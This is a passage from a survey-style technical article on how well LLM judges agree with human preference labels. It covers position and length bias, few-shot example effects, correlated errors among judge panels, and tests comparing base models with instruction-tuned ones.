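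Position bias could explain much of the difference in agreement. If each model's final prediction was no better than a coin flip on the pairs where it chose the same position twice, the extra small model matched people on about 79% of its remaining pairs and the large model on about 84%, a gap of 5 points instead of 15. The true figures are uncertain because the averaged probabilities may be informative on the biased pairs too, and because each model probably found its remaining pairs easier.

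Switching to a newer model can also raise agreement more than improving the instruction does. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 approved too many items when used in place of human annotators. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgments raised its kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.72. The models were probably further behind the experts than these figures suggest, because agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with a single person.

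A model's size predicts its agreement with people less reliably when the instructions are unclear. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had four open models rate shopping chatbots' replies from 1 to 5. With a short description of the scale, the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 matched people better on personalization than the 9-billion-parameter version (alpha 0.22 against −0.13). With the full guideline that the human annotators had received, the larger version did better.

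The guideline made the biggest difference for toxicity, where 5 meant a polite reply and 1 a hateful one. It raised alpha from −0.40 to 0.76 for the larger Qwen and from −0.54 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. Under the short description, Llama had partly applied the scale in reverse, and reversing its scores would have given an alpha of 0.39. Its poor result therefore came largely from using the scale incorrectly rather than from failing to recognize toxic replies. On bias and personalization, the guideline helped some models and hurt others.

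### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning raised PaLM 2's agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points on each task when the instruction was short. With the detailed instruction, the gain was 0.6 points on summaries and close to zero on the dialogues. Reasoning and detailed instructions may help partly in the same way, by drawing the model's attention to qualities such as accuracy and coverage. Generating several explanations and averaging the resulting predictions lowered agreement.

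Reasoning has a larger effect when one of the responses is objectively wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, and with the default prompt it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When they told it to solve the problem itself before judging, the number fell to 6. The remaining errors often came from copying a mistake in one of the answers. For example, GPT-4 could correctly calculate that 19 whole numbers satisfy |x + 5| < 10 when asked separately, but as a judge it repeated one assistant's faulty solution and arrived at 20. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate prompt and gave it that solution as a reference, which reduced the failures to 3.

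Many newer models reason at length before they answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares small Qwen 3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) with this reasoning on and off. On RewardBench, reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points and used less than twice the computation. Labelled examples brought modest gains and used more than eight times the computation.

The benefit of reasoning probably shrinks for stronger judges. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) also compares judges with and without reasoning, and examines how much accuracy could improve by picking the better verdict whenever the two differ. This potential gain was smaller for larger models because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

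### Examples, consistency and the balance of answers

The three worked examples made GPT-4 more consistent under order swapping, but Zheng and colleagues found that it matched human votes on MT-bench about as often with them as without. The longer prompts cost four times as much. GPT-4 had written the verdicts in the examples, so it could learn little from them about what the human labellers preferred. It could learn the format, and that A, B and a tie are all possible answers. One of the three examples ended in a tie, which may have led GPT-4 to declare more ties, and a tie in both orders counts as consistent.

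The examples also made the other judges more consistent. Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 63.7%, and GPT-3.5's from 46.2% to 55.0%. But GPT-3.5, which had strongly favoured the first answer without examples, now favoured the second more often, on 28.7% of questions compared with 16.2% for the first.

The balance of answers in the examples can by itself strongly affect a judge's decisions. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt.

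| Examples | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (two sets) | 55.0–55.5% | 61.5–66.0% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Extra "yes" examples made the judge far too lenient, while extra "no" examples hardly changed it. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the judge's existing tendency to say yes, which extra "yes" examples reinforce and extra "no" examples only offset. They used just one set of examples for each imbalance, and the set with three "yes" answers also contained a different mix of questions. In a related test with one example per set, "yes" examples also led to higher acceptance.

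The choice of example also mattered. Across five random draws of a single example, the video model's measured accuracy ranged from 53% to 71%, although here the example could also affect the answers themselves. The results of an experiment with only one set of examples may therefore reflect the choice of examples more than the effect of few-shot prompting.

### Fitting a judge to particular annotators

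*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether examples can convey one person's taste. Its 32 trained annotators compared replies from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with "neutral" as a third answer. Afterwards they watched a replay of their own work and explained their choices. Four models then predicted each person's other labels from one to eight of that person's examples. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

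| Prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Examples with labels | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Examples with labels and the person's reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Examples with labels and a log of the person's clicks | 45.7% | 49.2% |

Examples from the annotator whose labels the model was predicting gave higher accuracy than examples from other annotators, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so part of the gain comes from individual taste. Accuracy stopped rising after about four examples. The best setup the team recommends, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model without examples.

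Despite these gains, the models on average did only about as well as always guessing a person's most frequent label, with no significant difference on either task. The prompt design may partly explain this. He and colleagues balanced the examples between "neutral" and the other answers where they could, which prevents the kind of bias that Ahmad and colleagues found but also hides how often a person chooses "neutral". That frequency is fairly stable across tasks, with a correlation of 0.73 among the ten people who did both.

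The team also looked at cases in which a person disagreed with the majority, where predicting the majority label would always be wrong. The models gave the person's exact label in about 36% of these cases. This is only slightly better than random guessing, so it is weak evidence that the models captured the reasons people disagreed.

Another approach is to turn the examples into written rules. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, had a language model read 20 labelled pairs and propose principles that would explain the choices. A judge then counted how many principles each response in a new pair satisfied and picked the one with the higher count. Across five datasets, this raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 80.6%. All the net gain came from one dataset, which pairs secure with insecure code. Without the principles, the judge had been right only 45% of the time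 on that dataset. On the other four, the principles lowered accuracy by about a point on average. The code labels also reflect known flaws more than taste. On Anthropic's helpful dialogues, where people's requests and reasons vary widely, the team reports a score of 0.55 for the written rules, barely above chance, and 0.70 for direct preference optimization.

Janusko and colleagues replaced written instructions with a learned soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the text in the form the model uses internally to represent tokens. They trained 32 such vectors on 9,615 human-rated chatbot replies and left the model's own weights unchanged. This is supervised training on labels, so the results are not few-shot in the sense used here.

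Adding a soft prompt to the short description of the scale improved agreement for all four models on bias, toxicity and personalization. The larger Qwen model surpassed GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three. The comparison favours Qwen because the GPT models had only the short description, without the full guideline or any training on the labels. The team also used the test data to choose which of two soft prompts to report.

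Janusko and colleagues conclude that their experiments cannot separate what the vectors learned about the task from what they learned about using the scale and the annotators' particular standards. The larger Qwen model did just as well without the written description, so the vectors could convey the whole task. Vectors trained on toxicity also improved ratings on ToxiGen, a different dataset of toxic and harmless statements, so they had learned more than the habits of one group of annotators.

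### When examples help current models

Examples are most useful when people's labels follow a convention that the model would not guess from the instructions. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), adding one example for each possible label barely improved agreement in most tests. The main exception was fluency on SummEval, where Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Random guessing on a five-point scale would give 20%, so Claude had probably been using the scale differently from the annotators, and the examples corrected this. Instructions also rarely describe an individual's taste, and in that case the person's reasons helped more than their labels alone.

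Examples help less when a model already understands the task and the scale, and they can interfere with its reasoning. In *MedUPS* (2026), a paper on medical diagnosis, adding five answer-only examples lowered the accuracy of every open model and both frontier variants tested. The drop was largest for models that otherwise reasoned the most, probably because the examples led them to give shorter, less considered answers. Examples that include the reasoning might avoid this, but the researchers did not test them.

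## How agreement varies with the comparison

On open-ended questions, the prompted judges of 2025 and 2026 match people's choices about 70% of the time, well below the 85% that GPT-4 reached on MT-bench in 2023. Models from 2026 still match 79% to 85% of the MT-bench labels, so the judges have not become worse. Most of the difference comes from which pairs researchers compare and how they count the results.

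### Rates for recent judges

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined 27,734 pairs of responses from the human preference datasets Chatbot Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer and reduced every label to a choice between two responses. Gemini 3 Flash matched 70.5% of the labels, GPT-5.1 70.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 68.0%. Sampling error is about 0.3 points, so chance does not explain Claude's lower rate. Position bias may explain part of the gap, because Claude chose the second response 61% of the time, while people chose it 50%.

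GPT-5.1 did far worse on 10,418 pairs from two Reddit forums for academic and legal advice, where it agreed with people only about 30% of the time. Always choosing the opposite response would have agreed with them about 70% of the time. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute this to a difference in taste, since people on the academic forum tended to prefer short, informal comments and GPT-5.1 tended to prefer longer, formal ones. A data error that reversed the labels would produce the same figure, so the result needs replication.

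*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates for PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. The abstract gives 67%, while the averages in the results are 64.5% and 65.5%, depending on the method. These averages cover six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4-mini, on each dataset. The judges were given principles that a model had derived from labelled pairs, so the rates are not strictly zero-shot.

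Three smaller tests used newer judges. Krishnan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on two familiar kinds of preference data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) covers responses that differ in how they use what an assistant remembers about the user. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safe and harmful responses.

| Judge | Labels | Pairs | Ties | Agreement |
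|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's helpful dialogues | 40 | Forced choice | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | Stack Exchange answers | 40 | Forced choice | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Use of memory | 291 | Clear preferences only | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, average | PKU-SafeRLHF | 300 | Forced choice | 71% |

With 40 pairs, the sampling error is about 7 points, so the difference between the two GPT-5.5 results may be due to chance. The memory result is worse than always predicting the more common label. On the 136 pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, GPT-5.2 matched 58.8% of the labels, while that baseline would have matched 70.6%.

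### Where to put an advertisement

*LLMAdBench* tests a narrow preference about where an advertisement should appear relative to a chatbot's answer. It uses 258 conversations, each with an answer and a matching advertisement placed before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared these versions on six questions, such as which reads more naturally and which they prefer overall, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without the marker. They could also answer "tie", which the benchmark keeps as a third label, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

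The researchers tested eight zero-shot judges on about 3,700 held-out labels for each condition. They also used direct preference optimization to train Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, on the human labels from other conversations.

| | Marked as sponsored | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Best zero-shot judge | 48.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50.3% (GPT-5.4) |
| Majority vote of the eight judges | 47.9% | 50.4% |
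| Qwen 3 8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Pooling the judges' verdicts barely improved agreement with people's labels, but training the weakest model raised its agreement above that of the others. The labels therefore contain regularities that none of the zero-shot judges applied.

Many of these regularities concern ties. The accuracy figures for each label imply that about 17% of the labels in the unmarked condition are ties. GPT-5.4 almost never answered "tie", so it matched only 3% of them, while the trained Qwen matched 53%. GPT-5.4 matched more of the remaining labels, about 60% against Qwen's 56%. Qwen's whole lead over GPT-5.4 therefore comes from having learned to predict ties. Qwen also leads Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in that comparison it matched more of both the ties and the clear preferences.

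The judges also shared a preference that people did not have. When the advertisement was unmarked, people liked it best late in the answer, but seven of the eight judges favoured placing it after the answer, so a majority vote among the judges would not correct the error.

### Why the rates are lower than in 2023

The answers being compared have become closer in quality. Even in 2023, GPT-4 matched people on only about 70% of MT-bench pairs from models with similar win rates. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 leading models. GPT-4o matched 67.7% of these votes, excluding ties, whereas the older GPT-4 had matched 87% of early Arena votes.

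Agreement also depends on which judgments researchers count. Zheng and colleagues' 85% leaves out ties and every pair on which GPT-4 contradicted itself when the answers were swapped, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues counted every choice their judges made. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, agreement between judges and experts was 69% with ties and 77% without them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that Chatbot Arena voters can now choose A, B, a tie, or "both bad". Researchers who want two-way labels have to drop or reassign the last two kinds of vote.

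Agreement is lower still on subjective questions, but it remains high when people and models apply criteria that they can check. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether answers to legal questions met specific requirements. Its kappa with the experts' majority verdict was 0.715, which corresponds to about 87% agreement. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) reports 88.2% agreement on which system better answered questions about code, though this is between a panel of people and a panel of models rather than individuals.

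Most preference datasets have no such panel. A Chatbot Arena vote comes from one visitor, so disagreement among visitors limits how often any judge can match it. Wedgwood and colleagues do not report human-human agreement for their pairs, so their 70% could be close to the limit for those pairs or well below it.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reports that judges generally became less accurate on three datasets as outputs grew longer, but not on the others, so length is not a simple explanation for the lower rates.

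### Preference and correctness

A judge can agree with people without being able to tell which answer is right, so Frick and colleagues built a second set of labels to test for that ability. They had four models repeatedly answer questions in mathematics, science, coding and other areas, checked the answers automatically, and paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same model.

| | Human votes | Correct answers |
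|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.5% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3% | 63% |
| Always picking the longer answer | 59.8% | 46% |

Picking the longer answer helps to predict votes but not correctness. The judges have similar averages, but their accuracy varies widely between subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer in 86% of the mathematics pairs but 54% of the coding pairs, which is barely better than guessing.

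Stronger models outperform weaker ones by much more on correctness than on preference. The three judges that averaged 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF averaged 92% on 400 pairs from RewardBench, where most pairs have a clearly better response. Five small open models averaged 65% and 66% on the same two sets, so the stronger judges led by 6 points on the safety preferences and 26 on RewardBench. Noisy labels could explain this pattern, because they limit every judge's agreement. The preference labels could also reflect tastes that more capable models are no better at predicting.

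Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) examined in *JEV-as-a-Judge* which correctness judgements need a strong model. They compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheap service that returns a verdict and its probability without reasoning. JEV came within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality and safety, but it was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic, where a judge has to work out the answer. On longer prose with no reference to check against, every language model tested scored close to chance but still reported high confidence.

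Correctness labels cannot simply replace preference labels. Frick and colleagues trained nine versions of a Llama chatbot, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on the chatbots' responses. A reward model's accuracy in predicting human votes was a better guide to its chatbot's success than its accuracy in identifying correct answers, though nine chatbots are a small sample.

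### Comparing a judge with a length rule

Rules that ignore most of the content can match much of a judge's agreement with human labels. On AlpacaEval, always picking the longer response came within 7 points of the best GPT-4 judge. On *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large dataset of long answers, a simple statistical model using nine features of each answer matched 68% of the labels. That was the same as Gemini 2.5 and one point less than GPT-4o, although the statistical model had the advantage of training on human preferences. Length is a weaker baseline for Anthropic's dialogues, where the responses people chose were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

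Suppose people chose the longer response in 620 of 1,000 pairs, and a judge matches 680 of their labels. The length rule scores 62% and the judge 68%. Wherever the two pick different responses, exactly one of them is right, so the judge must be right on 60 more of those pairs than the rule. This can happen in very different ways:

| Pairs on which judge and rule differ | Judge right on these | Judge's accuracy where people chose the longer | Judge's accuracy where people chose the shorter |
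|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 100% | 16% |
| 100 | 80 | 97% | 21% |
| 300 | 180 | 81% | 47% |
| 456 | 258 | 68% | 68% |

A judge that differs from the length rule on 60 pairs almost copies the rule, and is usually right when it departs from it. A judge that differs on 456 pairs is equally accurate whether people chose the longer or the shorter response. If people chose the shorter response in half of all pairs, the first judge's accuracy would fall to 58%, while the second's would stay at 68%.

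The lead of 6 points therefore shows that the judge uses some information besides length. The lead's sampling error is between 0.8 and 2.1 points, depending on how often the judge and the rule differ. With only 200 pairs, the error could be almost 5 points, and the lead could be due to chance. The lead doesn't show how much the judge relies on length, or that the other information is about content, since the extra 6 points might also come from headings and bullet points.

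To find out, researchers can look separately at the pairs where people chose the shorter response. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as

length bias = accuracy where the longer response won − accuracy where the shorter one won

On the Arena votes where the shorter response won, GPT-4o matched people only 52.7% of the time. If that subset includes all such votes, it must have matched about 79% of the others. That is a length bias of 26 points, close to that of the judge with 300 differences in the example. The same check works for other superficial cues. Some judges of answers about images scored above 65% when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

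Another check is to compare answers of similar length. *AISE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of academic questions, compared judges with people on 173 such pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77, so it could predict preferences without much help from length. Li and colleagues controlled for style with pairs from RM-Bench, a dataset that varies how an answer is written while keeping its content fixed. They found that GPT-6 was much harder to mislead with style than JEV. GPT-6 led by 13.5 points when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one, compared with less than three points on ordinary preference pairs.

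### When favouring length is a correct prediction

People also reward length and style, so a judge that predicts their preferences accurately should do the same. Suppose 62% of people prefer the longer response in every pair and nothing else affects their choice. A judge that always picks the longer response then has the maximum length bias, 100 points, but no other judge can match more labels. A judge's length bias is therefore not an error in itself.

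It is also hard to tell whether people respond to length or to what the extra words contain. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the response designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then generated new versions to reverse which response was longer, but the added text could contain useful analysis as well as padding. Tests without human labels have the same problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions, which could reflect a bias toward length or a reward for completeness.

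A judge's preference for length makes its predictions worse only when it differs from people's. If several people label each pair, researchers can test for this on pairs where a clear majority prefers the shorter response, which a faithful predictor should also choose. Unless the labels were reversed, GPT-5.1 seems to have failed a test of this kind on the academic forum, where it kept favouring long answers although people preferred short ones.

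As on AlpacaEval, the length rule is much worse at ranking chatbots than at predicting single labels. Frick and colleagues ranked the 20 Arena chatbots by how often each judge or rule chose their answers. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.96 for GPT-4o's ranking and 0.34 for the length rule's.

### Errors that several judges share

If several judges make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of judges:

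effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel counts as n judges if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but as only one if they always err together (ρ = 1).

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the error correlation ρ was 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their majority vote matched 68% of the labels, below their individual average of 71%. Larger panels do little better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to 2.6 independent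 judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a different model helps more than adding another prompt.

With preference labels, disagreement among the human labellers can also cause correlated errors. If every judge always picked the response most people prefer, all of them would be counted as wrong whenever a labeller chose the other one. Their errors would be perfectly correlated even though each judge predicted the majority preference perfectly.

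Wedgwood and colleagues found that their three judges agreed with each other on about 82% of pairs but with people on only about 70%. This result has the same ambiguity. If each judge independently picks the popular response 90% of the time and each person picks it 75% of the time, two judges will agree on 82% of pairs and a judge and a person on 70%, even with no shared bias. Two people would agree on 62.5%, which is plausible for open-ended questions.

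Several labels per item can separate the two explanations. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) used 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people and five models, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the average correlations between their scores.

| | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
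| Made-up content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

Noise in the human scores cannot explain the low agreement in the first two rows. On language quality, a judge that gave the average score of a large group of people would have a correlation of about 0.60 with any one person, well above the 0.357 between two people. The real judges reached only 0.207, yet they agreed with each other as much as people did, so they must share standards that differ from people's. The gap between judges and people is much smaller for the task's requirements, which a judge can check. Averaging more judges did not close the gap on the subjective questions, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge.

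## Testing base models against instruction-tuned ones

In the GPTScore experiments, base models scored summaries by likelihood almost as well as tuned ones, which suggests that much of the agreement with people comes from pretraining (the initial training to predict text). A more direct test is to have a base model and its tuned version judge the same pairs. But tuning also trains a model to answer questions, which can raise the tuned version's agreement with people even if tuning adds no information about what they prefer.

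### What a fair test requires

A base model continues text, and in its training text a question is often followed by something other than its answer. After a prompt that asks which of two responses is better, the model may write a third response, another question, or the kind of comment a forum user would leave. Suppose it gives "A" a probability of 0.04, "B" 0.02 and all other tokens 0.94. If it writes freely, only about 6% of its outputs begin with a verdict, but if we compare only the two letters, A has a 67% chance. The low rate of verdicts reflects the kind of text the model predicts will come next, and says little about whether it can tell the responses apart.

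A fair test therefore has several requirements:

- The two models are the base and tuned versions of one model, with the same size, architecture and pretraining.
- Both judge the same pairs, and neither has trained on the human labels for them.
- Each model gets a prompt that suits it. For a base model, this could be a document with several worked comparisons, each ending in a letter, so that a letter is the natural next token.
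- Researchers read the verdicts from token probabilities and average them over both orders.
- Both models also do a control task in the same format with an obvious answer, to check that they can do the format at all.

The choice of prompt can decide which model scores higher. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) tests a base model by having it complete sentences and its tuned version by having it answer through a chat interface. The base model scored 0.116 higher overall and did better on every kind of fact, even though the researchers had given the tuned version extra help. If they had tested both models through the chat interface, the tuned one might well have scored higher.

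Even comparing a base model with its own instruction-tuned version rarely isolates the effect of instruction tuning. Meta's Llama Instruct models, for example, were also trained on human preference labels, so a gap between them and their base versions could come from either kind of training. Tuning also somewhat affects recent base models, because the web now contains a lot of text written by tuned chatbots.

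The comparison also requires a tuned model that is a competent judge. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65.7% on RewardBench overall but 49.8% on its hard chat pairs, which is no better than guessing. If the base version also scored 50% on those pairs, we would learn nothing about the effect of tuning. Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct scored 76.1% on the same pairs, which leaves more room for a difference between the base and tuned versions.

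The control task can distinguish models that have the same agreement rate for different reasons. Suppose a base model follows the task on only 30% of pairs and picks a letter at random on the rest. If it picks the better response 70% of the time when it follows the task, it matches 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50% = 56% of the labels. A model that always follows the task but picks the better response only 56% of the time has the same agreement rate. On control pairs, which have an obvious answer, the first model scores 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65% and the second scores 100%.

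If a model follows the task equally often on both sets of pairs, we can estimate how often it recognizes the better response:

recognition = 50% + (agreement − 50%) / (2 × control accuracy − 1)

With 56% agreement and 65% control accuracy, the correction gives an estimate of 70%. It also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 pairs, an error of 1.6 points in the agreement rate becomes about 5 points in the estimate. Finding a prompt that the base model follows is therefore much better than correcting for one it doesn't follow.

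### Anthropic's comparisons of 2021 and 2022

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from Anthropic, provides early evidence that base models already agree with people. The team wrote 221 pairs of responses to test whether models favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, with about fifty pairs for each quality and the rest for other behaviour. They tested pretrained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

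The researchers did not ask the models for a verdict. They scored each response *a* to a query *q* by

log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

which measures how much more probable the response becomes once the model has read the query. Suppose the reply "It depends on your situation" has a log-probability of −8 after the query and −10 without it, while a detailed answer has −60 and −90. Plain likelihood favours the stock reply. The ratio favours the detailed answer, by 30 to 2, because that answer is much more specific to the query. It therefore corrects for the advantage of common phrases, although it may favour long answers, since every relevant word can add to the total. Askell and colleagues report that using this ratio instead of the mean token probability made a significant difference to the results.

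Larger models did somewhat better even when they were given only the query. The team then added a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. This raised accuracy and made it improve more with model size. The larger models also got better at the harmlessness pairs, although none of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. The prompt contained no comparisons or preference labels, so it mainly showed what kind of speaker the assistant was. The models must have learned from pretraining that such a speaker avoids causing harm.

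Askell and colleagues also trained models to behave as if the prompt were always there. Those models are no longer strictly base models, although this training used no preference labels either.

An important weakness of the test is that the researchers wrote both responses in each pair and decided which was better, so the difference is probably clearer than between two responses sampled from one chatbot. The models did best on honesty, and Askell and colleagues note that those pairs probably depend most on a model's general capabilities. A high score could partly reflect knowledge of facts rather than of what people like.

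Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that models could pick the better response in well over 90% of the original pairs. They added 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle harms, for a total of 438. In some of the new pairs, the worse response is evasive and the better one is both harmless and helpful.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" compares preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels with pretrained language models, at sizes up to 52 billion parameters. The pretrained models received each pair as a multiple-choice question, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the options. Training on human labels still gave an advantage at the sizes tested, but the advantage shrank as the pretrained models improved with size. The researchers expected pretrained models larger than 52 billion parameters to be competitive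 with the preference models.

The larger models were significantly more accurate when they reasoned before answering, and averaging over five samples of reasoning raised accuracy a little further. These gains may not have come from base models. The graph's caption mentions only pretrained models, but according to the text, the team used either a pretrained model or one trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful. When the researchers later used reasoning to produce labels for training, they chose the helpful model because it usually reasoned better. The results without reasoning are therefore safer evidence about base models.

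In the same paper, a base model labelled about 183,000 pairs for harmlessness, guided by 16 written principles and a few worked examples. The team trained an assistant on these labels and human labels for helpfulness. Crowd workers found it significantly less harmful than assistants trained only on human labels. The comparison partly favoured the new assistant, because the team told these workers to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones, whereas the team's earlier human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Even so, labels that disagreed with people most of the time could hardly have produced this result.

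### Labels from base LLaMA models

Smaller base models did much worse in *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), which used the same labelling method with Meta's LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. LLaMA wrote two responses to each of about 40,000 conversations from Anthropic's dataset, then judged each pair under Anthropic's principles. The researchers compared the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" to label each pair, trained a preference model on these labels, and tested it on 2,000 pairs with human labels.

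The table shows how often the preference models agreed with people. In the last two rows, the labels come from Yang and colleagues' own method, which doesn't require LLaMA to judge anything.

| Source of the training labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B as judge, zero-shot | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA 30B as judge, zero-shot | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| LLaMA 7B as judge, few-shot | 40.6% | – |
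| LLaMA 30B as judge, few-shot | 57.0% | – |
| Contrasting prompts, LLaMA 7B | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| Contrasting prompts, LLaMA 30B | 55.9% | 66.7% |

The table shows how often preference models trained on LLaMA's labels agree with people, not how often the labels themselves do. A preference model may agree with people more often than its labels do, because training can average out random mistakes, or less often if it learns a misleading shortcut. The table is therefore better evidence of whether LLaMA's labels tended to match human preferences than of how often they did.

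On harmlessness, the rate was 35.6%, with a sampling error of about 1 point. Labels without relevant information would have led to a rate near 50%, so the preference model must have systematically favoured responses that people considered more harmful. LLaMA 7B's zero-shot labels were therefore correlated with something that mattered to people, but in the wrong direction.

Yang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Several of Anthropic's principles also include helpfulness as a criterion, and the most helpful reply to a dangerous request may be the most harmful one. A small base model asked which response is "less harmful" may also react to the word "harmful" and choose the more harmful response. In both cases, the model would distinguish between the responses but misapply the question.

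Worked examples raised the rate by 5 points with the smaller model's labels and by 11 with the larger model's, but even then the rate was above chance only with the larger model's labels. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern on 254 conversations that crowd workers had rated as either extremely harmful or not harmful at all. Yang and colleagues took those results to mean that a base model needs both worked examples and well over 10 billion parameters to do better than chance.

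The helpfulness results are much more favourable to base models. A preference model trained on LLaMA 30B's zero-shot labels, without any human labels, matched people's preferences 66.2% of the time. With the best prompt Lee and colleagues found, the tuned PaLM 2 matched them 69.1% of the time on Anthropic's helpful dialogues. The 3-point gap is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different pairs and only the PaLM 2 figure measures the language model's own judgments.

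Yang and colleagues' own method shows more directly that a base model can be better at distinguishing harmful from harmless responses than its judgments suggest. They had LLaMA write one response after a phrase such as "harmless response" and another after "harmful response", and labelled the first as preferred. Then they had LLaMA judge the same pairs, trained one assistant on each set of labels, and asked GPT-4 which assistant was less harmful. The assistant trained on the original labels won 86% of the comparisons with LLaMA 7B and 55% with LLaMA 30B. The smaller model could write responses that differed in harmfulness, but it was bad at identifying the less harmful one.

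The study did not include a tuned version of LLaMA as a labeller, so it cannot show how much tuning would have helped.

### The scrambled-text check

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of Gemma 3 12B. The labels record decisions that people made in the course of their work or reading: whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a US agency responded to a public comment on a proposed rule, and whether readers upvoted a story.

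The language models scored each text on 24 criteria, and a statistical model trained on the labels combined the scores into a prediction of these decisions. The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with a positive outcome gets a higher prediction than one with a negative outcome. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

To check that a model could judge at all, the researchers mixed 30 real texts with 30 scrambled ones, each made by pooling the words of two real texts and shuffling them. A model passed if a real text received a higher average score than a scrambled one at least 80% of the time.

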